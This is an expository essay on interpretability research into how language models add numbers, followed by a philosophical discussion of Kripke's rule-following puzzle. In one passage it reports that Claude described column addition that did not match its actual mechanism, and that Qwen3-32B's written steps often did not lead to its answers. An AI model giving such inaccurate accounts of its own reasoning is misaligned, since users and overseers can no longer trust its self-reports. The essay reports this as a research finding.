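The result fits all three accounts partly because the task is finite. Each of the 113 numbers appeared in dozens of training sums, so the new sums were only new pairs of familiar numbers. There is no larger number to try. An added 114th token would start with a random code, and nothing in the network would supply its angle. Marcus's condition that a network should add correctly well outside its training range therefore cannot apply. A complete lookup table would also answer every possible question correctly, so only inspecting the network could distinguish it from the clock method.

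The task can also be extended to sums of more numbers. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that a network with only two units that compute sine waves can handle sums of any length. Networks with the more usual kind of unit, whose response is made of straight lines, need more bends as the sums get longer. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and each number must still come from the same finite set.

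Ordinary addition also needs information that the position of a clock hand doesn't provide. On a ten-hour clock, 2 + 3 and 7 + 8 both end at 5, but only 7 + 8 produces a carry. A network with only the hand's final position can produce the correct digit in that column but can't determine whether to add 1 to the next. Language models also use circular codes for numbers, so they must get the carry from other information, such as the approximate size of the sum.

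## What language models compute when they add

The small networks in the previous section had one task and so few weights that researchers could work out the whole calculation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, has about 8 billion weights in 32 layers, and addition is a tiny part of what it does, so researchers can't work out its method from the weights in the same way. Instead, they measure its internal activity while it adds, or change that activity and see how the answer changes.

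### Reading a network and changing it

The activity at any point in a network is a long list of numbers. A probe estimates some quantity, such as the last digit of the sum, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the products. Researchers adjust the weights on some problems and test the probe on others, without changing the network. If the probe does well on the test problems, the activity contains information about that quantity.

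Barman and colleagues probed two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one plain and one with number codes, on 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. They read the activity at the point where the model starts its answer. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which the probe was right.

| Quantity | Chance | Plain | Number code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number | 10 | 87.0 | 99.6 |
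| Last digit of the second number | 10 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 50 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Last digit of the sum | 10 | 12.7 | 84.8 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 1 | 1.4 | 9.6 |

The number code and the training that came with it raised the probe's score for the sum's last digit from 12.7% to 84.8%. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because the extra training rewarded the model for internally encoding features such as the carries. This version's accuracy still collapsed on numbers longer than any in its training.

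The plain version's low score of 12.7% doesn't prove that information about the last digit was missing. That version added well within its training range, so it must have worked out the last digits at some point. About half of the probed sums have four digits, which Llama writes as two tokens, so it doesn't need the last digit when it starts writing the answer. In the other half, the digit may have been present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

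A probe that accurately predicts the units digit from a network's activity shows that the activity varies with that digit, but not that the network uses this information to produce its answer. To test that, researchers need causal interventions, such as switching off part of the network, pushing its activity towards a chosen value, or copying activity from one problem into another. Copying gives particularly clear predictions. If certain parts of a model determine the units digit, copying their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the second answer to 573.

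Llama 3.1 8B stores the twelve months on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so it might answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving six places round. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Their probes found the circle at the word "August" throughout the network. But their interventions showed that the model combines August and six in layer 18, at the last position in the text, where the probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months before layers 22 to 25. The model therefore adds the months in some way other than moving round the circle.

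Interventions also have weaknesses. Switching off neurons can disrupt a calculation even when those neurons only carry information for it, and copying activity into a network can put it in a state that never arises naturally. If the search for the right part to copy is flexible enough, it can also fit two different programs equally well, as it did in the counting networks Grant and colleagues studied.

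### Neurons with narrow patterns

Each layer of a transformer moves information between positions, then processes each position separately with thousands of units called *neurons*. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that matter for arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. They used problems like "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations with numbers small enough to be single tokens, and kept only the problems that the model got right.

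Nikankin and colleagues copied activity from one problem to another to find the parts of the network that affect the answer. In Llama 3 8B, attention brings the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network make the right answer more likely. The researchers then kept these parts intact and replaced the activity of all the others with its average. On a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged scores 0, this model scored 0.96. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough for a high score.

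Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorized sums or a coherent algorithm.

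Interventions support the idea that these neurons produce the answers. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. When the researchers switched off neurons of every type that fitted a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other neurons. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The same was true earlier in training. The final set of neurons built up gradually, with no sign that it had replaced an older method, whereas the small networks that learned modular addition had first memorized their sums.

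The problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer. That looks more like the imprecise use of a method than the lack of one, since we might expect fewer matching neurons on the problems it got wrong if its bag of heuristics had too few for them.

Calling the neurons a "bag" also depends on how the researchers sorted them. They chose the types by eye and counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with a type exceeded 60%. They acknowledge that such categories reflect human ideas. Someone looking at single neurons in a network that adds with clocks would also find remainders and ranges.

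### Clocks in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe such a system in GPT-J and two other models. In their account, the model represents a number $a$ by nine quantities:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \ \text{ and } \ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity is the number's size, and each of the four pairs gives the number's position on a clock with $T$ hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this code a *helix* because a circle combined with a straight line makes a spiral. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to score the possible answers. At some layers, the helix for the sum matched the model's activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

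A model that adds this way may not need to carry. For 36 + 59, moving 59 hours on from 36 on the hundred-hour clock leads straight to 95. People carry because they split the numbers into columns, but this clock represents each number as a whole. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so the model, like the small networks, needs other clocks to tell them apart, such as the two-hour clock, where neighbours are on opposite sides.

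Feucht and colleagues found neurons that work like this in Llama 3.1 8B. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of the layer's neurons, do most of its adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group pushes the activity towards the right position on a clock with that period. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just those two made the model give more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

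We can't determine from the helix alone how a model combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the appearance of a helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm known from small networks. But the Pizza method also finds the right answer on each circle, by a different calculation. Feucht and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work on number codes for not demonstrating how models compute with them.

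In Llama, each neuron calculates two weighted sums and multiplies them. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one factor from each of the two numbers being added. For example, one neuron's first factor responded to hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and its second to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The Clock requires multiplying information from the two numbers in this way. In ordinary addition problems, however, both factors of every neuron responded to both numbers, so it is less clear how closely the model follows the Clock there.

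That example also shows how close a heuristic is to an algorithm. The neuron alone stores one entry of a small table, namely that a multiple of five plus a number with remainder 1 has remainder 1 when divided by five, but it and the rest of its group form part of a clock that adds any two remainders.

### One adder for months, hours and numbers

According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than moving round the circle of months.

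They tested this by finding the small part of the model's activity that holds the result, separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Then they copied it from one kind of problem into another. Copying from 6 + 8 into any question about months should produce "February", and it did, about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should produce 14. The model gave that number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Answers 100 too high are consistent with the clocks, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them.

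The copied activity also differed between questions with the same answer. Three and fifteen both correspond to March, but the model gave different numbers for them. A model that worked only with the twelve months would not need to distinguish them.

Some of Llama's wrong answers came from converting the total to a month. It often got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but when Feucht and colleagues copied the result from such a question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. An experimenter who scored only the months would have attributed these mistakes to poor addition.

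In the strictest test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary sums and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. To change July to June in "four months after March", they shifted the activity from 7 to 6 on every relevant clock. This usually worked, but they had to set the clock signals to ten times their normal strength. The researchers suggest that these signals may not fully control the later steps.

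The simplest statistical account, in which a model learns separate associations for months, hours and sums, doesn't easily explain this reuse. It gives no reason for the same few neurons to handle all three, or for a result to keep its meaning when researchers move it between tasks. The mechanism resembles an operation over variables, since it works the same way whether an 8 stands for August or eight o'clock. But Llama was surprisingly unable to do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it can't combine its adder with every conversion someone asks for.

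The adder doesn't seem to depend on numerals either. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the connections that five models use for "2 * 1 + 3" and for "two times one plus three", and found them similar. The models used different connections when they only had to spell out the same expression in words, without calculating. Number words are common in ordinary text, so this is a much easier test than the one with arbitrary symbols, on which language models did badly.

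### Rough size, last digit and carries

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a related split in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the sum to the nineties, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. This is much like the pair of shortcuts that gives 125 for 68 + 57.

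They traced these paths in a "replacement model", which *Circuit Tracing* explains. In this model, parts that are easier to interpret replace the original model's blocks of neurons and are trained to imitate them. The paths could differ from those in Claude itself wherever the imitation is poor.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described column addition, including the carried 1. It probably learned this explanation from text written by people, but learned to add in a different way. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes another math problem where Claude settled on the final number first and then produced steps that led to it.

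Barman and colleagues found a similar mismatch without looking inside a model. They gave Qwen3-32B a rule for adding one column at a time and asked it to write down every intermediate state. It got 594 of 1,000 sums right, but only 28 of those had written steps that led to the answer it gave. For 55,900 + 40,560, the steps ended at 100,000, but the model gave the correct answer, 96,460. It must have found the sum some other way. Li's warning that a model's working is just more output applies to these cases.

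*Modular Arithmetic* reports a finer division into separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Baeumel and her co-authors looked for neurons whose activity depends strongly on the digits in one column. They then copied each group's activity from one sum to another, using three-digit sums without carries. The table shows how often this changed the intended digit of the answer and left the other two unchanged.

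| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These figures are for the best of several cut-offs for including a neuron in a group, so they are somewhat inflated. Even so, a change to a single digit is a very specific effect, because each of these numbers is one token in all three models and the tokens do not separate the digits. The larger Llama also got every sum right, which makes its low figures hard to interpret. It may do more of the calculation outside these neurons, or have back-up mechanisms that the copying left intact.

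The researchers then tested what happens when the copied digits require a carry. They copied the units activity from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231. The units digits are then 7 and 5, which sum to 12, so column addition would change the answer from 578 to 582. Across 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry (572 in this example) gained much more probability than the answer with it. The units group apparently doesn't send the carry to the tens, and *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that a separate mechanism handles it.

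This result is a small problem for the idea that the model combines a last digit with only a rough estimate of the sum. The estimate would still be about 578, which is closer to 582 than to 572, so we would expect 582 rather than 572. The tens digit seems to come from a more precise source.

### How the model stores the problem

McCoy and colleagues studied how a model stores the question, whereas most of these studies examine how it finds the answer. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's internal activity has the structure Smolensky proposed, in which fillers are bound to roles.

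The researchers first decide which fillers and roles to look for. In −2 + 3 × −4, the fillers are the numbers and operators, and the roles are their places in the expression. DISCOVER then learns a list of numbers $\mathbf{f}_i$ for each filler and $\mathbf{r}_i$ for each role. It binds each filler to its role with a tensor product, as in the earlier example of a 7 as the first operand, and adds up the results:

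$$\mathbf{h} \approx W\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the network's activity, and $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ stretch, rotate and shift the grid of products. Training adjusts all these values until the formula matches the real activity as closely as possible.

To test the formula, McCoy and colleagues replaced the activity of GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, with values computed from the formula. They did this in all 25 layers, for every part of the input that varied between problems, so the model had to answer using the formula's values. They ran the test on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, and it fell most on arithmetic.

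The formula has many adjustable values, but how well it fits also depends on its form. It fit worse when the researchers gave every filler the same role, so that the formula recorded which items were present but not their order. The best version used roles specific to each task and assumed that the activity at each token also encodes the tokens before it.

The formula also let the researchers edit a problem inside the model. To change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, they subtracted the code for "3 in this place" and added the code for "8 in this place". The answer should change from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and so did edits that swapped two numbers. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because the model's answers changed to match the edited codes.

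The evidence for variable binding is weakest in arithmetic. If a network builds "3 in this place" from a code for 3 and a code for the place, DISCOVER should be able to predict combinations that it didn't see when learning the formula. This was the test that bore most directly on variable binding. In the other five tasks, DISCOVER predicted unseen combinations much better than a network without such reusable parts would allow, but in arithmetic it did not. The arithmetic problems used only whole numbers from −9 to 9 in a few places, so GPT-OSS might have a separate code for each number in each place, which would work just as well for these edits. Noise could also explain the failure, as McCoy and colleagues note for such tests in general.

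Even a perfect result would not show how the model computes the answer. There are only 13,718 expressions of this kind, so GPT-OSS could store each one as numbers in particular positions and still look up the answer in a table. McCoy and colleagues compare their aim to describing the structure of a finished feather without explaining how it grows.

### Arithmetic and memorized text

Removing the weights a model uses for memorization is another way to test whether it has memorized its sums. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined how sharply a model's error rises when its weights shift in a given direction. The average error over a large amount of text rises steeply for directions that matter to many passages and only slightly for directions that matter to a few, which are the ones a memorized passage mostly depends on.

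When the researchers removed those directions, the models recited much less memorized text. They also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but kept most of their logical reasoning ability. In one of the paper's examples, the edited model did better than the original at evaluating a logical expression.

This result doesn't show that the models had memorized their sums, because the method separates weights by how many texts use them. A general procedure for addition could easily be among the weights that few texts use, since most text contains no sums. For example, Llama's 28 neurons can add any two numbers up to 100, but they are very few and probably contribute little to an ordinary sentence. Merullo and colleagues describe arithmetic as dependent on specialized directions, whether or not the model has memorized the individual problems.

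A model can also switch from calculating results to retrieving memorized ones. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a network with 86 million weights on an Indonesian school method that works from left to right, with every step written out. They blocked the flow of information between particular steps to find which steps the network relied on. It first learned to follow the procedure, and later began to retrieve intermediate results without working through them. Its final accuracy on new problems was over 80%. Children go through a similar change when they stop counting on their fingers, and in both cases the memorized results come from practising a rule.

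### One method or several?

Nikankin and colleagues say that language models add without an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they use one. Both groups studied GPT-J, so the disagreement can't simply come from studying different models. To a large extent, they describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to even results is a heuristic when considered alone, but it is also part of a group that acts as a clock with two positions, even and odd. Clocks like this one, together with the number's size, make up the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

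The digit groups partly fit this picture too. *Modular Arithmetic* examined the most sensitive neurons in each group and found that one for even results was in the units group, while one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The paper suggests that the heuristics are fragments of the digit circuits. It calls this analysis small and preliminary, but the result makes sense, since whether a number is even depends only on its last digit.

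The three studies report very different shares of neurons because they looked for different kinds. Two looked for neurons with a strong effect on the answer: Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, and Feucht and colleagues needed 0.2% of those in one layer. The third looked for neurons whose activity varies with a digit, and about 60% of the neurons in Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the digit groups. Many of those may have little effect on the answer.

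Researchers disagree about how language models compute the tens digit. A separate circuit for the tens would need the carry from the units, whereas a model that adds whole numbers on a hundred-hour clock would have no tens column and so no carry. The main experiments on digit groups can't distinguish these methods, because they used only sums without carries, where both give the same digits. The test with a copied carry favours separate digits, but the model may have computed the carry before the point where the researchers intervened. Researchers could decide between the two methods by moving a model's hundred-hour clock forward a few places, past a multiple of ten. The tens digit should change if the model adds on the clock, but not if it computes the digits separately.

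How much these results support the symbolic or the statistical account depends on how the models handle larger numbers. In nearly all the sums in these studies, the numbers and the answer each fit in a single token, so the models were working with a finite set, as the small networks were with their 113 numbers. A set of clocks that covers every number up to 1,000 is a general method within that range, but it doesn't provide a way to add numbers beyond it. For longer numbers, a model has to add several tokens and pass carries between them, which is where Llama 3 8B had trouble with six-digit sums.

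Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. *Modular Arithmetic* found that when the model was producing the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, it used a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that soon faded, and none for the units. The smaller group may check for a carry. If so, the model checks only one column ahead, as other models' errors on sums like 246 + 155 had already suggested.

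## Why no finite set of sums identifies a rule

Each experiment so far has compared addition with a particular alternative, such as the shortcut that looks one column back for a carry. Ruling out that shortcut leaves others, and the list never ends. In *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, Li gives the example of a child who has to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 and writes 111. She may be listing the solutions of

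$$(x-1)(x-3)(x-5)(x-7)(x-111) = 0$$

which fits the first four numbers as well as "write the next odd number" does. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*: the same evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's version of the problem comes from his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which develops an argument he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called *quus*:

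$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The threshold of 57 is arbitrary, and since nobody has added every pair of numbers, the sceptic can always choose a larger one. He accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 and that her memory is perfect, but he asks what makes it true that she meant addition. Kripke called the suggestion that she meant quus "absolutely wild", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), but he thought that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

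She might reply that she learned a method, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. But the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she may have meant *quount*, which gives a different result for large heaps. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, lists column addition with carrying as another possible reply. The sceptic can likewise suggest that "do the same in the next column" meant something else from the fiftieth column on.

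Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If a speaker means addition by "+", some fact about her makes this so.
2. That fact must rule out quus and every similar function.
3. All the facts about her, including what she has done, what she has in mind and what she would do, fit at least one such function as well as they fit addition.
4. Therefore, she does not mean addition by "+".

Kripke found this conclusion "insane and intolerable", since the same reasoning would apply to every word anyone uses. Most replies reject the third step.

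### What it computes and what it should answer

The sceptic asks for a fact about which function the speaker has been using, and for an explanation of why 125 is the answer she *should* give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates these two demands.

These questions are easy to separate for a network. If it answers 999 + 1 with 900, an observer can describe the function it computes without calling anything a mistake. The observer needs a standard to call 900 wrong, and the people who trained the network or asked the question supply one because they wanted the sum. Proponents of the symbolic and statistical accounts agree that the right answer is 1000 but disagree about what the network computes and how.

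*The paradox and the solution* (2020), a philosophy course handout, stresses that Kripke's sceptic thinks there is no fact about what the speaker means, not just that we can't find it out. The sceptic also differs in this from an experimenter, who can assume that there is a fact about how a network would answer an untested sum and has to discover it from a limited number of tests. That is a hard but ordinary scientific problem. It becomes Kripke's problem only when a claim about the network covers numbers too large for it to take in at all.

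### The finite record of a language model

Barman and colleagues apply the puzzle to language models by treating the training data as the model's history of use. If a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits can also add 24-digit numbers, this only extends the history, which still fits a quus-like function that differs from addition starting at 25 digits. They conclude that success on new problems, however unfamiliar, cannot by itself establish that a model has learned the rule.

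That conclusion follows. They are less convincing when they also conclude that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use, and when they describe the collapse on longer numbers as what the plus/quus problem predicts. A learner whose examples fit many rules can pick the wrong one, but that doesn't make the mistake likely. Children also learn to add from a finite number of examples. Kripke's argument applies equally to a network that never makes a mistake, so a collapse can't confirm it.

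The collapse matters because networks often do behave in a quus-like way, with a threshold close to the longest numbers in their training. Nobody seriously believes that a person adds normally up to some number and then answers 5, but for a network such functions are among the likeliest alternatives to addition. The length experiments are therefore worth doing even though they can't exclude every threshold.

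Barman and colleagues propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it to new cases. They gave ten models 214 school word problems, each paired with a problem that had the same structure but a different setting and different numbers. A model had to write a formula for the original problem, then use that formula to solve the new one. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the new problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%, but the gap widened when they had to use a formula, to 86.9% and 72.0%. Barman and colleagues' own argument implies, however, that even a perfect score would not identify the rule a model had learned, because 214 more correct answers are still a finite record.

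### What a system would do

One reply to Kripke appeals to *dispositions*, meaning how something would behave in given circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Perhaps the speaker meant addition because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier.

This reply works rather well for a network. Without added randomness, its weights determine its answer to every sum it can take as input, including sums nobody will ever try. But the experimenter still has to find out what those answers are. Barman and colleagues ask what justifies assuming that untested sums resemble the tested ones.

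A person's dispositions are also finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before reaching the end of them. They fit a function that agrees with addition for every number she could manage and gives 5 for the rest. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, but a person would need an enormous brain to add such numbers, and what she would do with a different brain is little evidence of her actual dispositions.

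The same problem arises with networks. McLeish and colleagues' networks had learned position codes only up to about 119. To test whether they were disposed to add 500-digit numbers, someone would have to give them new codes, and their answers would depend on which codes they were given.

Defining what people mean by their dispositions also makes it hard to identify mistakes. Suppose a man always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If he means whatever function his answers fit, then 28 is correct. The philosopher Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers people give under normal conditions, such as when they are not drunk or exhausted. This helps with occasional slips, but the man who never carries may make the same error under normal conditions.

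### Simplicity and built-in bias

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which needs an extra clause. The philosopher David Lewis thought this was roughly right. He argued that addition is the more natural thing to mean, because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while following quus means doing something different.

Kripke objected that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact we can't observe directly, as physicists do with electrons, whereas his sceptic denies that any such fact exists. People also seem to know what they mean without comparing hypotheses about themselves. These are good objections when the question is how a speaker knows her own meaning, but they don't apply to an experimenter testing a network from outside, who is in much the same position as the physicist.

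An experimenter needs to know what is simple for a network. A program for addition is shorter than one that changes its behavior past some threshold, but shortcuts use fewer digits. A network that has never been given a digit in the seventh column may fail there without having learned an extra rule for that column. The hypothesis a mathematician finds simplest can therefore be unlikely for a particular network.

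Designers can build in a bias towards the right rule. Position coupling does this to some extent, because it makes the same instruction work in every column. Barman and colleagues accept that such biases help, but argue that they don't give a model a general ability to learn rules. They also discuss a proof that transformers can carry out any computable procedure. They argue that this proof shows someone could program a transformer to add, but doesn't show that a transformer would learn to add.

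Every learner that generalizes from examples, including a child, must favour some continuations over others, so it would be unfair to count a network's built-in bias against it while ignoring the biases that people bring to the same task. But it matters how specific the bias is. Weight decay, which favours small weights in any task, gives a network much less information about addition than labels that line up the columns do.

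### Correction by other people

In a response he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke stopped looking for a fact about the individual speaker and asked instead when other people are entitled to say that she means addition. They are if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like mistakes in a familiar procedure. A customer who asks a grocer for five apples depends on this kind of agreement. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) similarly describes a rule as something that people learn, apply and correct in a shared practice.

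Blackburn objected that a community is finite too. All the sums people will ever do also fit a function that differs from addition at some larger number. And if a lone speaker can't distinguish what is right from what seems right to her, it's not clear why a community can.

Barman and colleagues argue that other people continue to correct a speaker, whereas a model taking a test faces only a fixed list of problems and answers. This difference is smaller than they suggest, since developers can retrain a model on its mistakes and users can correct it during a conversation. Their stronger point is that a shared practice settles which answers count as correct but doesn't show what ability produces them. For example, a pupil, a calculator and a language model could all give answers the grocer accepts, and people could still disagree about the methods they used.

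### School exams and chip tests

In practice, we use tests to decide whether someone or something can add. Schools give children exams, and manufacturers test chips. Li points out that such tests give us an "operational guarantee", which seems to be all we want in everyday life, though they don't refute the sceptic. The difficulty is deciding what a language model should have to do to provide the same guarantee.

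Exams and chip tests work partly because the testers already know a lot about what they are testing. A chip that adds two 64-digit binary numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try. But engineers have the design, so if the chip repeats the same small circuit for each digit, they can check the circuits and the connections between them. Teachers rely instead on having seen many other children make mistakes. A few subtractions that require borrowing across a zero will catch several well-known errors in procedure.

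Nobody designed the method a language model uses to add, and researchers know much less about how it can go wrong than about how a child's can. Passing the same exam is therefore weaker evidence that a model can add than that a child can. This difference comes from background knowledge, not from Kripke's puzzle, which Li notes applies to people and language models alike. If a finite record showed that a network had no rule, it would show that people had none either, so the puzzle can't support the view that people follow rules while networks only match patterns.

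### Does it help to look inside?

Li suggests that we could judge people and models by how they reach their answers. Kripke doubted that even a machine's workings could settle which function it computes. Burgess (2016) explains Kripke's reasons in *Kripke on Functionalism*, using the transcript of a 1984 lecture. Every physical machine has limited capacity and eventually breaks down. Let *nultiplication* be a function that gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous limit, and zero otherwise. A machine that multiplies reliably within its capacity fits both functions. Saying that it would go on giving products if it didn't malfunction assumes that it is a multiplier, because what counts as a malfunction depends on what the machine is supposed to do.

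We can ask what a calculator's designers intended, but we couldn't do that with a device that fell from the sky. A trained network is in between, because people chose its task but not its method.

In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) makes the point with an even simpler device, a wire that passes on up to ten electrical pulses but outputs nothing if more than ten arrive. The wire could be a limited device for copying numbers, or a perfect device for "quidentity", which copies small numbers and turns large ones into zero. The physical facts are the same either way. Ramos-Díaz concludes that physical facts alone never determine a mathematical rule, and that people must therefore have abilities that go beyond the physical.

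This is a large conclusion to draw from the example of a wire. One could also accept that people are adders only in the sense that the wire is a copier, and that there is no further fact about numbers too large for them to handle. Edward Stabler, who devised the example, argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the standard account of physical computation can answer Kripke without assuming what it has to prove.

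The two descriptions of the wire give the same predictions, whichever is right. An engineer who knows why the wire stops at ten can predict what a better wire would do without choosing between the descriptions. Similarly, a researcher can check whether a network has a part that detects long numbers and changes the answer, or whether it uses the same procedure throughout and runs out of position codes. Both networks might fail at the same length, but only the second is likely to improve if given more codes.

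Knowing a machine's mechanism can also justify predictions about a vast number of untested sums. Kripke explained in his lecture that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add, although it can't multiply. If it receives the digits one column at a time, starting from the right, it only has to remember the carry. Each column has 200 possible cases, because there are 100 pairs of digits and the carry is 0 or 1. A researcher who checked all 200, and knew that the machine used the same part for every column, could predict its answer to any sum for as long as the part kept working.

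Researchers also rely on a finite number of observations to conclude that a system uses the same part every time. In a language model, they intervene on a sample of problems, and their description usually fits only approximately. Even knowing every answer may not be enough to identify the method. Researchers can check every answer in modular addition, yet they still disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms.

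Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite-state automaton*, a simple kind of abstract machine. David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system that implements a program must also be set up to behave correctly in situations that don't arise. Causal interventions test this directly by creating such situations. They can't test every state, but they exclude many descriptions that would fit the normal answers just as well.

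### Achilles and the tortoise

It might seem that a network must have the rule if it can state it. In 1895, Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a dialogue that shows why this isn't enough. His example was from geometry, but it works equally well with a carry. Achilles wants the tortoise to accept the last of these statements:

- If a column adds up to ten or more, carry 1.
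- This column adds up to 12.
- So carry 1.

The tortoise accepts the first two but does not draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise: "If the first two statements are true, carry 1." The tortoise accepts that too but still doesn't carry. Achilles can keep adding premises forever, because each one is another statement to accept. At some point the tortoise has to infer the conclusion. Li compares this to correcting a reasoning model that keeps repeating true statements without acting on them.

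Barman and colleagues tested whether models that have a rule can apply it. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 word problems. It solved 181 of the 191 paired problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when they were on the largest scale in the test. The researchers also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer if it reached a number that wasn't. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

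People can state a rule and still fail to apply it, particularly in long calculations. A calculator adds without being able to state how, and so do most people when they do easy sums. Any system that follows written instructions must carry out some steps without consulting further instructions, or it would never start. A network could therefore add without being able to describe column addition, and its ability to describe the method is not good evidence that it adds that way.

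### What finite tests can do

Suppose an experimenter assumes that a network always adds correctly and gives up this hypothesis at the first wrong answer. Barman and colleagues discuss this procedure as *learning in the limit*. The experimenter will change their mind at most once, and if the tests eventually cover every sum, they will end up with the right hypothesis. But until they find a wrong answer, they cannot know whether they will find one later.

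If a network makes occasional slips, the experimenter instead has to compare how well different hypotheses predict the results, which is what Bayes' rule is for. Consider two hypotheses about how a network adds numbers from 0 to 999:

- *C*: It uses column addition but makes random slips, so it gets 90% of sums right, whatever the digits.
- *G*: It makes no slips but looks only one column back for a carry. If the digits there add up to 9, it guesses, except in the units column, which never receives a carry.

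*G* also predicts about 90% accuracy on random sums. Under *G*, the network guesses when the tens digits add up to 9 and when the hundreds digits do. Each happens in 10% of sums, and half the guesses are wrong, so the network gets 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of sums right. Even 1,000 random sums with 900 correct answers would hardly favour either hypothesis.

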